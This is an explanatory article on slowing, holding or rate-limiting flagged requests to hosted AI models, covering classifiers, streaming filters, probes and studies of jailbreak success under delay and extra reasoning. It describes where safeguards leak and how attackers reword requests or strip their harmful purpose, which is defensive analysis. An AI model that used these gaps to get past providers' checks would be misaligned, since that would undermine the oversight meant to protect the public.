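# Slowing Flagged Requests to an AI Model as a Safety Measure

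## What does it mean to slow down a flagged request?

Slowing flagged requests is a safety measure against possible misuse of an AI service. The service's operator delays suspicious requests, or lets each account send only a few in a given period, instead of refusing them. The measure applies to hosted models such as Claude and ChatGPT, which run on computers the operator controls. People reach these models over the internet, through the operator's own app or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests.

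A flagged request is one that an automated check has marked as possibly harmful. The check is usually a classifier, a program that scores a request or a response for likely harm. Classifiers miss some harmful requests and flag some harmless ones, which are called false positives. Slowing is appealing largely because it does less harm than refusal when the flag is a false positive. A student who asks a harmless question might wait ten seconds for an answer instead of getting none. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for software developers, describes delaying a response while the company runs further checks as an "initial, lower-consequence intervention".

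In everyday use, "slowing" a request can refer to three different measures. An idle delay adds waiting time during which the service computes and checks nothing. A held response is one that the service keeps back until a check on it has finished. A rate limit caps the number of requests a sender may make in a given period. Two related terms are latency, the time between sending a request and receiving the response, and throttling, which means deliberately reducing how fast a service responds to a sender.

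### The path of a request

Suppose a biology student types a question about a toxin into a study app. The app forwards the question to an AI provider, along with a key that identifies the app maker's account. The app may also attach a code that identifies the student. OpenAI recommends these codes, which it calls safety identifiers, so that it can act against one person without cutting off everyone else who uses the app.

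The request first reaches a gateway, a server that checks the key, looks up the account's limits and decides whether to let the request in. A classifier is then the first program to examine what the student asked. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. Text that the student never typed can therefore trigger a flag.

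Some providers run two classifiers in sequence because a good one takes a lot of compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a small classifier screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger one. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the larger classifier. A later version, run on real traffic, flagged only 0.05%. A provider would therefore slow roughly one exchange in ten if it acted on the first classifier's flags, but only about one in two thousand if it waited for the final decision.

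If the request gets through, the model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A check can run on the output while the model is still writing. The classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues process the new tokens in batches and evaluate them together with the question, because a passage that looks harmless alone may be harmful as an answer to it. OpenAI's arrangement for biology pairs a fast classifier that identifies the topic with a reasoning model that decides whether the user may see the response. *Exstill* (2026) summarises this arrangement in a review of how the large providers screen traffic. Finally, the text streams to the app and appears on the student's screen.

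Every one of these checks takes some time, even when nobody intends to slow anyone down. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of external safeguards for language models, measure this cost as

extra delay = T(guardrail + model) − T(model)

where T is the average time to a complete response and "guardrail" is their word for the external check. If a model alone takes 4.0 seconds and the same model with a guardrail takes 4.6, the extra delay is 0.6 seconds. Throttling adds time on top of that, on purpose.

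An operator can add the delay at almost any point between the request and the response. The gateway can hold a request before any program reads it, or reject it. A flagged request can wait in a queue before it reaches the model. The model can spend longer computing its answer. The service can hold a finished answer until a check is done, or deliver it slowly. Fastly, a company that delivers web traffic for other firms, publishes a recipe called *Slowing down responses (tarpit)* that sends the response very slowly so that an attacker cannot send requests as fast.

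### Idle delays and held responses

The simplest published idle delay is probably Cloudflare's *Slow down suspicious requests*. Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, and the example is a few lines of code that a website owner can install on that network. When a request has a bot score below 10, the code waits five seconds, passes the request unchanged to the website's own server, and returns the server's response unchanged.

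The bot score estimates whether a person or a program sent the request, with low scores for likely programs. Cloudflare's example therefore targets bots, not harmful content. Somebody typing a dangerous question by hand would face no delay, and a harmless script that collects weather data might wait five seconds every time. An AI provider could keep the delay code and replace the bot score with a classifier's harm score, but that would differ from the use Cloudflare describes.

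A second template, Cloudflare's *Delay action*, applies to requests that score below 30 on one chosen part of a website and delays them by a random five to ten seconds. In both examples, the delay doesn't depend on the sender's record, so the thousandth suspicious request waits about as long as the first. An operator who wants repeat senders to wait longer needs a delay schedule, a rule that sets each delay based on the sender's past flags. In an exponential schedule, for example, each new flag multiplies the delay by a fixed factor.

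How much an idle delay reduces the number of requests depends on whether the sender waits for each answer before sending the next request. Someone who sends a request, reads the answer and tries again every ten seconds makes 360 requests an hour, and a five-second delay reduces that to 240. A program that sends a hundred requests at once still gets a hundred answers, each five seconds late, unless the operator also limits how many requests one account may have open at the same time.

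The length of the wait for a held response depends on the check. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the default mode on Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies use hosted models. Bedrock collects one or more chunks of the response, scans them, and sends them to the user only after the scan is complete, which AWS acknowledges adds latency. OpenAI reserves a longer hold for users who may be breaking its rules, and if the response fails the check, the user sees none of it.

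An idle delay and a held response can look identical to the student, who watches a loading symbol for five seconds either way. They differ in whether the provider learns anything during that time that could change what it does next.

### Rate limits, token buckets and HTTP 429

A rate limit leaves the speed of each answer alone and restricts how many answers a sender can get. Many services enforce it with a token bucket, an algorithm from network engineering. Each account has a bucket that holds a fixed number of permits. (The algorithm's name calls the permits tokens, but they are not the tokens of text that a model writes.) Every request uses up one permit. The service adds new permits at a steady pace until the bucket is full, and it refuses any request that arrives when there is no whole permit left.

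Imagine a bucket that holds three permits and gains one every 20 seconds:

| Time | Permits available | Requests sent | Served | Refused | Permits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 s | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 s | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The sender can use the three permits in a burst, but must then keep to the refill rate. A bucket of size b that refills at r permits per minute allows at most b + rt requests in t minutes. Here the limit is 3 + 3 × 60 = 183 requests in an hour, however the sender spaces them.

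A counter that resets every minute is easier to build than a token bucket, but it can let through too many requests around the reset. With a limit of three a minute, a sender could make three requests in the last second of one minute and three more in the first second of the next, and the counter would allow all six, while the token bucket would serve only three. Anthropic states in *Rate limits* that its API uses a token bucket that refills continuously. It also warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so a short burst can hit the limit even when the total for the minute is modest.

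Providers count text as well as requests. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists limits on requests and text tokens, per minute and per day, and whichever limit the sender reaches first applies. An account limited to 20 requests a minute reaches that limit after 20 very short messages, however many tokens it has left.

These ordinary limits don't depend on what a request is about. Anthropic says they are meant both to reduce misuse and to manage capacity, and they are high. The smallest standard allowance it lists for the model Claude Opus 5.5 is 4,000 requests a minute, or about 67 a second, far more than anyone trying out different wordings by hand would send. To restrict flagged requests in particular, a provider needs a separate, much smaller bucket that loses a permit only when the classifier flags something.

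When a sender goes over the limit, the service usually replies with error 429. The code is part of HTTP, the rules web programs use to exchange requests and responses. Nottingham and Fielding (2012), in *Additional HTTP Status Codes*, defined it as "Too Many Requests". The reply may include a Retry-After line, which gives the time to wait before a new request. In their example, a website allows each user 50 requests an hour and sends "Retry-After: 3600", which is one hour in seconds, to users who exceed that limit. They let the operator decide how to identify users and count requests. They also noted that sending a 429 uses server resources, so a server under heavy attack may do better to drop the connection without replying.

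After a 429 error, the sender has to wait and make the request again, whereas with an idle delay the connection stays open and the answer arrives without another request. Retrying too early achieves nothing and may make things worse, because failed requests also count toward the limit, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*. OpenAI also advises that software that receives no Retry-After value should wait longer after each failure. The sender's own software makes these pauses, so they differ from a delay schedule, which the provider imposes.

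### Blocking, weaker models and human review

A provider can also respond to a flagged request in other ways, most simply by blocking it. Anthropic blocks any request that its classifiers identify as an effort to extract a model's internal reasoning. A block can come before the model produces any text, or midway through a response, when the user has already read part of it. Anthropic also charges for some of the requests that it refuses before any output, including biology requests, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge makes each attempt to obtain a harmful output cost money, much as a delay makes each attempt take more time.

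Senders can also be blocked. When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has violated its policy, it completely blocks that user's safety identifier. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels first gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, the organisation loses access to the model, usually after seven days.

Another option is to answer at once with a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5, which cannot give a malicious user as much help. The user gets a weaker answer instead of a delayed one. False positives are a problem here too. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, almost all biology questions were sent to Opus 5. The company later reported that a narrower classifier had cut biology-related switches by about 85%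 in its tests.

Human review is slower than any of these, and the provider has to decide what the account may do in the meantime. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily limit access to its cybersecurity models while it reviews suspicious activity. If the customer has supplied safety identifiers, OpenAI can revoke a single user's access after human review and warnings.

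At the extremes, these measures overlap. A rate limit of zero is a suspension. An idle delay of five days would use the same code as one of five seconds, but hardly any sender could tell it from a block.

### How slowing might reduce harm

Slower service might lead to fewer harmful outputs in several ways. The most direct would be if the model wrote safer text when the service took longer to answer. Here it matters whether the model computes during the added time or only starts later.

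Holding a response works by giving a safety check time to finish before the user sees the answer. A thorough classifier, or a second model that reasons about the answer, may need several seconds, and the provider cannot take back text that the user has already read.

Rate limits reduce the number of attempts a sender can make in a given time. Delays do the same if the sender makes one request at a time. This matters because people who want a forbidden answer often reword the question until one version works. Suppose that, on average, one wording in 200 works. A sender who can make 100 attempts an hour will need about two hours, while one whose account is limited to 20 flagged requests a day will need about ten days.

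The sender may also give up before then. Unlike the limit itself, this depends on the sender's patience and how badly they want the answer, and even a short idle delay could cause it.

Finally, slowing flagged requests gives the provider time to respond. If an attack takes ten days instead of two hours, the provider's staff have ten days to notice a series of flags on one account, read the requests, and close the account or fix the weakness the sender was looking for.

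## Does a delay by itself change what the model says?

Delaying a request does not by itself make a language model's answer safer. The model computes nothing while the request waits, and it normally starts from the same inputs it would have had without the delay. The answer can still change if something else happens during the wait, such as an update to the model.

### How a model produces its text

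A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, using the text so far and its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The server picks a token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

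The operator can adjust how random the choice is with a setting called temperature. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a defence against misuse, gives a formula in which a temperature of T changes each probability P to a new one proportional to P^(1/T). Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.5 these become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at a temperature of 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. At a temperature near zero, the server almost always picks the most likely token.

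Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, write the probability of a response as

π_θ(y | x, s)

where y is the response, θ the weights, x the user's request and s the system context, meaning the instructions that the operator places before the request. They add that the share of unsafe responses also depends on the sampling settings and on whether the model reasons before it answers. Clock time does not appear anywhere. As long as the weights, the inputs and the settings stay the same, a delay of d seconds therefore leaves the risk unchanged:

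P(harmful answer | request, d) = P(harmful answer | request)

If a request has a 2% chance of getting a harmful answer, sending it a thousand times will produce about 20 harmful answers. Delaying each request by a minute doesn't change that chance, so there will still be about 20.

A delay may change an individual answer. Picking tokens requires random numbers, and some programs start their random number generator from the clock, so the same request can get different text at noon and a minute later. The delay doesn't change how likely each answer is, just as waiting a minute to roll a die doesn't change the chance of a six.

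If the operator adds the delay after the model has finished, the text already exists and the wait cannot affect it. The model isn't running during an idle delay. The idea that waiting might help probably comes from experience with people. Somebody who waits an hour before replying to an angry letter may write a milder reply because their brain keeps working during that hour.

### What can change during the wait

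Many apps insert the current date or time into the model's input. If the app checks the clock after a ten-second delay, the input might contain 14:03:17 instead of 14:03:07. Even this could change the answer, because the model computes its probabilities from the whole input, and small changes in wording sometimes have large effects. Latif and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, fulfilled 13.1% of harmful requests in their original wording and 91.5% in the most effective of 20 other styles. However, they searched for styles that would make a difference. A time ten seconds later is no more likely to push the model toward refusing than toward answering.

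An operator could also insert a note telling the model that a classifier has flagged the request. The note might well make refusals more common, but the operator could add it without delaying the response.

A delay can also change tool results, because a model that searches the web receives whatever is online when it searches. During the wait, a website could remove dangerous instructions, or somebody could publish them. Neither is likely to happen within ten seconds, and there is no general reason why one would happen more often than the other.

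An update to the model or the classifier is the change during a delay most likely to favour safety. Suppose a provider learns in the morning that a certain wording gets past its classifier, and fixes the problem at noon. A request that arrives at 11:55 and waits ten minutes will reach the improved classifier. The delay helps here only because the provider made the fix and the wait lasted until it was in place. If a provider updates its system once every 30 days, about one in 260,000 requests delayed by ten seconds will be waiting when an update happens.

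Updates can also make a service more permissive. The narrower biology classifier that Anthropic introduced for Fable 5 sends fewer questions to the weaker model, so a request that waited through that change could get an answer from the more capable one. Later versions of a model aren't always safer. Latif and colleagues tested OLMo 3, a family of open models, at successive stages of training. One branch's rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests in the AILuminate test set rose from 4.8% after the first stage of fine-tuning to 9.8% after the last.

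The last way a delay can change the model's output is through rounding. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and a request that waits may end up in a batch of a different size. Batch size can affect the order in which the computer adds numbers, and because the computer rounds after each addition, a different order can give a different total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 both times, and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

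LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums, so the same prompt can lead to different text depending on how many other requests share the batch. Willison (2025) quotes a passage that gives varying load as the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* summarises a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts on standard software, but only one text once the arithmetic no longer depended on the batch.

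Most of these variations don't affect safety. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) looked for cases where a different batch turned a refusal into an answer or the reverse. In a test on three small models, the automated safety verdict changed in 0.51% of cases. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and judged 17 to be real, which lowers the estimate to about 0.16%.

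The direction of the changes varied between tests. Across 15 models, Kadadekar counted 159 changes from answering to refusing and 81 from refusing to answering, which would favour safety. In a separate test of how the other requests in a batch affect the answer, 28 of 31 changes went in the unsafe direction. That test found no overall effect, but it could not have detected a difference smaller than about 4.7 percentage points. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspicious cases on one server, standard software reproduced 22 of the changes, and software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch reproduced none.

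A provider could therefore remove this source of variation by changing its software. Delaying requests wouldn't help, because a request delayed by ten seconds may join a larger or smaller batch, and neither is reliably safer.

### HoneyTrap

Some researchers present delay as part of a defence. Li and colleagues built HoneyTrap, a system that responds to suspected attacks with delays and vague or misleading answers. It is meant for conversations that start harmlessly and become harmful over several turns.

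HoneyTrap uses four agents, each a language model with written instructions for its role. The Threat Interceptor answers vaguely and after a delay, which is supposed to grow as the attack becomes more sophisticated. The Misdirection Controller writes replies that look useful but contain nothing an attacker could act on. The Forensic Tracker records how the attack develops, and the System Harmonizer reviews the other agents' output and adjusts the defence. HoneyTrap is meant to keep attackers busy with an unproductive conversation, instead of refusing and letting them try something else.

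Li and colleagues tested HoneyTrap on 100 harmful conversations of three to ten turns. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, in versions from 2023 and 2024 that are now several generations old. Other language models acted as judges and scored every reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5. An attack succeeded if at least one reply in the conversation scored 4 or more. For comparison, the same conversations went to models with one of four simpler defences, which add fixed text to the prompt, such as a reminder to behave responsibly. The average success rates were:

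| Model | Attack success with HoneyTrap | Attack success with the best simpler defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4 | 5.7% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.4% | 26.4% |

HoneyTrap also gave attackers at least one misleading reply in 53% to 67% of conversations, compared with 24% to 32% for the best simpler defence on each model.

Some of the gaps in the table may be too large. Li and colleagues also list results for seven kinds of attack, and adding up the successes gives somewhat different totals. By that count, 6 out of 100 attacks on GPT-4 succeeded with HoneyTrap and 8 with the best simpler defence, a difference that could easily be chance. For Gemini the counts are 10 and 25, which is close to the published averages.

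The improvement, whatever its exact size, cannot be credited to delay. Li and colleagues ran an ablation study, which compares versions of a system with some parts removed, but none of their five versions used only a delay. The versions were no defence, the Misdirection Controller alone, the Controller with the Threat Interceptor, the Controller with the System Harmonizer, and the full system. The Threat Interceptor adds both delays and vague answers, so either could explain a better result when it is included. The appendix has no test of delay alone either.

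Li and colleagues also do not say how long HoneyTrap made anyone wait. The delay appears as an instruction to the Threat Interceptor, but a language model cannot pause because its instructions tell it to. It can write that it is thinking, but separate code would have to hold the reply back. Li and colleagues report a total of 1.2 to 1.5 seconds per exchange and about 0.3 seconds for each call to an agent, so four calls in a row would take 1.2 seconds with no deliberate delay. Their measure of the resources that an attacker wastes counts tokens, not time.

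The scoring could not have detected an effect of waiting, because the judges rated only the text. A harmful reply that arrived a minute late would have received the same score as one that arrived immediately. The attacks also came from a prepared set of conversations, so no attacker could give up because of the delay.

An idle delay would be fairly simple to test on its own. Experimenters could send the same harmful requests to one model many times, delay half of them at random, and have judges score the answers without knowing which requests were delayed. The probability formula predicts no difference between the two groups. Human testers who are free to retry or give up might behave differently with a delay, but that would change the number of attempts, not the model's answers.

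### Time spent reasoning

A model can also spend the extra time computing. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they give a final answer, and providers often hide these steps from the user. The steps become part of the text from which the model computes its answer, so they can change what it says. If x is the request, r the reasoning and a the answer, then

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

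where the sum runs over every piece of reasoning the model might write. An idle delay leaves all of these probabilities as they were. A setting that makes the model reason for longer changes which reasoning it is likely to write, and therefore how likely each answer is.

Suppose a model's reasoning includes the relevant safety rule 70% of the time when the model receives a certain harmful request. If the chance of a harmful answer is 1% when the reasoning includes the rule and 10% when it doesn't, the overall risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%. If longer reasoning includes the rule 90% of the time, the risk falls to 1.9%. But longer reasoning could also include a justification for answering, which would raise the risk.

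Evidence that reasoning helps comes mainly from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models reasoned and measured how often attacks succeeded, without specially training the models against these attacks. Many of the tasks had one clear correct response. In one example, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with added text meant to produce a wrong answer. On most of these tasks, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the amount of reasoning increased. The same happened when a web page contained instructions meant to mislead the model.

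They also tried 35 known attack techniques on 60 harmful requests. For each request they looked only at the worst tenth of the responses, as if the attacker already knew which techniques worked best. More reasoning almost always made these responses safer.

In another experiment, 40 people attacked o1-preview by hand without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts at each of five levels. Zaremba and colleagues then tried each successful prompt at the other levels:

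| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The averages for the three middle levels barely differ. Each average is based on only 20 successes, so the exact figures are uncertain.

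The results were worse when an automated attacker could rewrite a harmful request up to 25 times. It usually succeeded within a few attempts, however much the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues think the scoring was flawed, because the attacker often removed the harmful purpose from the request. That left a question about information with legitimate uses, and answering it may not break OpenAI's rules. They may be right about the rules, but someone with a harmful purpose would still have obtained the information.

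At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in cases with a typical amount. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops. Asking for more reasoning may therefore help on average, even though it doesn't help in the cases where the model reasons longest.

Studies of smaller models have mostly found that reasoning makes answers less safe. Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, attacked nine models with four methods and compared the results with and without reasoning. The most informative comparisons involve Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, because the same model can run either way. The most successful attack on Qwen3 8B, which has about eight billion weights, worked 22.9% of the time without reasoning and 40.2% with it. There were exceptions, such as one attack on the 1.7B version, whose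 success rate fell from 75.6% to 55.2% with reasoning.

Yang found even larger differences with models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, including a rise from 3.1% to 86.2%. But in those comparisons, one model gave the answers with reasoning and a different model gave the answers without it. The two models were trained differently, which could explain much of the gap.

Harmful answers also tended to follow longer reasoning in Yang's tests. The length may not have caused the harm, since detailed instructions take more planning than a refusal. About a third of the harmful responses mentioned an educational purpose. Yang also reports that about 80% contained words associated with refusal, and concludes that the models usually recognised the request as harmful. The 80% figure probably overstates how often they did, because the word list includes phrases as common as "never" and "is not".

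The content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length. Yang started the model's reasoning with two sentences about checking whether the request is safe and refusing if it isn't. For Qwen3 8B, this reduced the attack's success rate from 40.2% to zero. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the same attack's success rate fell only from 97.1% to 97.0%. Two sentences take very little time to process, so the improvement in the larger model did not come from a longer wait.

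The newest comparison, by Latif and colleagues, measured how often Qwen3 models gave unsafe final answers to harmful requests. They kept the weights the same and only switched reasoning on or off:

| Model | Unsafe answers without reasoning | Unsafe answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

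The rate rose for all four models, although the increase for the largest one could be due to chance (p = 0.0535). When Latif and colleagues also counted unsafe material in the reasoning, the increases were 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points. That count matters most for open models, whose users can read the reasoning.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to the large hosted models that would be behind a throttling system. Three commercial models in the same study gave unsafe answers to only 2.5% to 5.5% of harmful requests, so they were already much safer than the Qwen3 models. *Get RICH or Die Scaling (2025)* argues that extra computation adds more robustness to models that are already robust, which could explain why OpenAI's models benefited and the small Qwen3 models did not. A model that has learned detailed safety rules can apply them while it reasons, but a model with little safety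 training may only get better at carrying out the request. This explanation is uncertain because the studies also used different attacks and ways of judging the answers.

Additional safety training can reduce unsafe responses from a model that already reasons. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on 30 example requests, half of them harmful. With reasoning still switched on, it then responded unsafely to 9.9% of new harmful requests, down from 15.4%. Its score on a mathematics test barely changed.

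A provider could therefore have the model reason for longer about flagged requests instead of adding an idle delay. Zaremba and colleagues point out that operators can increase reasoning when the stakes are high. The provider would have to test this on its own model first, because the setting that protected o1-preview might make another model's answers more harmful.

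## What happens when a response is held back while it is checked?

The harm prevented by holding back a response depends on how good the check is and how much text the user sees before the check finishes.

### OpenAI's delayed streaming

Most chat services stream their answers, sending each piece of text as soon as the model writes it. When OpenAI suspects that a user is violating its policies, it may hold back the whole stream until additional checks finish. Streaming begins if the response passes, and the request stops before any text appears if it fails. OpenAI suggests that apps show a loading spinner in the meantime, presumably so that users don't think the app has frozen. The delay is the mildest penalty OpenAI lists for suspected abuse.

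OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a help article from 2026, explains the same kind of hold to users. A longer version of the article gives the wording of the notices. While the check runs, the user sees a notice that the request needs additional safety checks, which can take extra time. If the response fails the check, the user sees "This content can't be shown". OpenAI adds that a notice does not by itself mean the company has found a violation. The first notice, for example, appears before the check has reached a result.

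The content of the current request or response can trigger the additional checks. So can a large number of recent biology or cybersecurity requests that OpenAI's systems rated as potentially risky. In the second case, the checks may run on everything the account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in a family of three. Someone who has asked many questions about software exploits might then have to wait for answers to unrelated requests, such as one for a recipe. The account-wide checks are temporary, but new risky activity extends them, so OpenAI gives no fixed duration. The user's record can affect whether a check runs, but the length of each wait depends on how long the check takes.

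A user who doesn't want to wait may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, which doesn't use these additional checks. Luna is less capable, and OpenAI's other safeguards still apply to it.

A pause can also come in the middle of an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, in Sol and Terra. If the activations suggest that the model is about to write something harmful, the system stops sending text while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it is, the answer ends there; otherwise, it continues. The user has already read everything before the pause, so the classifier has to react before the harmful part begins.

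### Why streaming makes checking harder

A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 12 seconds to write a 600-token answer. Streaming lets the user start reading almost at once. But an answer can turn harmful halfway through, and the provider can't take back the text it has already sent. An app can delete the text from the screen, but the user may have copied it, and a program that sends requests through the API can save every piece as it arrives.

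The beginning of an answer is also hard to judge. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on a small open classifier, gives the example of a response that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. Stopping the answer there will interrupt many legitimate chemistry lessons, but waiting for more text may let the user read the first steps of the procedure. Checking the whole answer before showing it removes the need to guess how it will continue.

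Operators can arrange the check in several ways. Suppose again that the model takes 12 seconds to write its answer. A thorough check takes 2 seconds, and a quick check of one second's worth of text takes 0.2 seconds:

| Arrangement | First text appears | Answer complete | Harmful text the user may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the whole answer before release | 14 s | 14 s | Only what the check misses |
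| Check the request while the model writes | 2 s | 12 s | Anything the request gave no sign of |
| Hold back and check one second of text at a time | 1.2 s | 12.2 s | Pieces that looked harmless on their own |
| Check after display | Almost at once | 12 s | Everything sent before the check catches up |

Checking the whole answer before release is the safest arrangement if the checks are equally good, but users lose the benefit of streaming. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, its Guardrails, an optional filter for requests to AI models and their responses, doesn't support streaming. Ordinary users would notice this loss, but it is easier to justify for the small share of users whose requests a classifier has already flagged.

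A check can save time by running while the model writes. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, describe a defence that receives each request at the same moment as the model. If the model finishes first, the system stores the text until the defence has decided. If the defence finishes first and objects, the system cuts the model off. The total time is then roughly

T = max(T(model), T(check)) + overhead

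instead of T(model) + T(check), or about 12 seconds in the example instead of 14.

DoubtProbe reads only the request, so it can miss harm that appears only in the answer. Lenin and colleagues point out that a harmless question about pesticide toxicity can lead to an answer that turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. Their classifier also reads the answer, and scores each token from 0 to 1 while the model writes the next one. It stops the answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row each score at least 0.70. The higher threshold catches very short harmful answers, and the lower one catches answers that become harmful gradually.

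### Microsoft's two filter modes

Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two modes for Azure OpenAI, a service through which companies use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. Customers can choose whether the service holds back a short stretch of text while checking it or displays the text first and checks it afterward.

In the default mode, the service buffers the answer one chunk at a time and runs its filters on each chunk before releasing it. If the filters block a chunk, the service returns an error, but the user may already have read several earlier chunks. Filters that judged each chunk separately could also miss instructions spread over several of them.

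In the asynchronous mode, the user gets every token immediately and the filters check the text afterwards. If they find a violation, the stream stops. Microsoft guarantees that a violation will be signalled within about 1,000 characters of the violating content, or around 170 English words, which is enough for a short set of instructions. In one of Microsoft's sample responses, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the filter for protected text stops the answer, but only after the service has sent the entire flagged passage of about 990 characters.

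Microsoft tells customers who choose this mode to remove such text from the screen themselves. It recommends the default mode for uses such as public chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal programming tools and creative writing assistants.

Some customers switch to the asynchronous filter because the default mode is slow. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI apps, addresses complaints that text from Azure arrives slowly and in big chunks. Based on users' reports, it lists switching to the asynchronous filter as one solution. The text then flows smoothly, but the user may see it before the filters have checked it.

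### How long checks take

Published times for a check range from under a millisecond to about a second and a half. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, cite measurements by Albrethsen and colleagues of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models, which are separate models that screen requests or responses. Cloudflare's filter typically adds about 500 milliseconds. Arora (2025), in *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard*, measured 1 to 1.5 seconds with a guard model from Alibaba. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison:

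| Check | Time | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Range cited by Khatri and colleagues | 4–1,430 ms per turn | Different guard models |
| Cloudflare | About 500 ms per request | Llama Guard 3 8B on Cloudflare's own service; large requests can take longer |
| Arora | 1,000–1,500 ms | Qwen3Guard in a hands-on test |
| Lenin and colleagues | 22.2 ms per token | One response at a time on one H100 chip |
| Lenin and colleagues | 23.7 ms per step | One token from each of 64 responses on the same chip |
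| Probe by Khatri and colleagues | Under 1 ms | Reads the activations of LLaMA-3.1-8B |

Lenin and colleagues report a much lower figure of 0.37 milliseconds per token, which they get by dividing the 23.7-millisecond step by the 64 responses that the chip monitors at once. This is a fair measure of the chip time used per token, but each response still has to wait for the full step. At 23.7 milliseconds a token, the classifier can keep up with a model that writes about 42 tokens a second. If a faster model wrote 600 tokens in 6 seconds, the classifier would need about 14 seconds to read them one by one. It could catch up by reading several tokens in each step, as the classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues do, but it would then react slightly later.

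The fastest check in the table is a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations of the model it monitors. The model computes those activations anyway, so the only extra work is running the probe. Khatri and colleagues measured their probe at under a millisecond, while the model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate its text. The probe runs at the same time as the model, so it adds almost no delay.

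The probe's recall, the share of harmful items it caught, varied between data sets. It caught 98.5% of harmful requests in one, but Khatri and colleagues had left out requests disguised to get past safeguards. In two others it caught 81.4% of harmful items. The probe is very fast, but a provider that relied on it alone would miss almost one harmful item in five on those two data sets.

Large providers therefore use probes together with slower checks. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system with probes adds less than a fortieth as much computation as a classifier that reads every exchange in full. Testers attacked the system for more than 1,700 hours and found no method that reliably got detailed answers to all the forbidden questions.

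*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar combination of a probe and a language model at Google DeepMind, for requests related to cyberattacks. The system accepts the probe's decision when its score is very low or very high, and sends the requests in between to the language model. With the language model handling about 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the uncertainty is large. If the language model took two seconds, only those 8% of requests would wait for it. Kramár and colleagues also warn that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

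### Why a longer hold doesn't catch more

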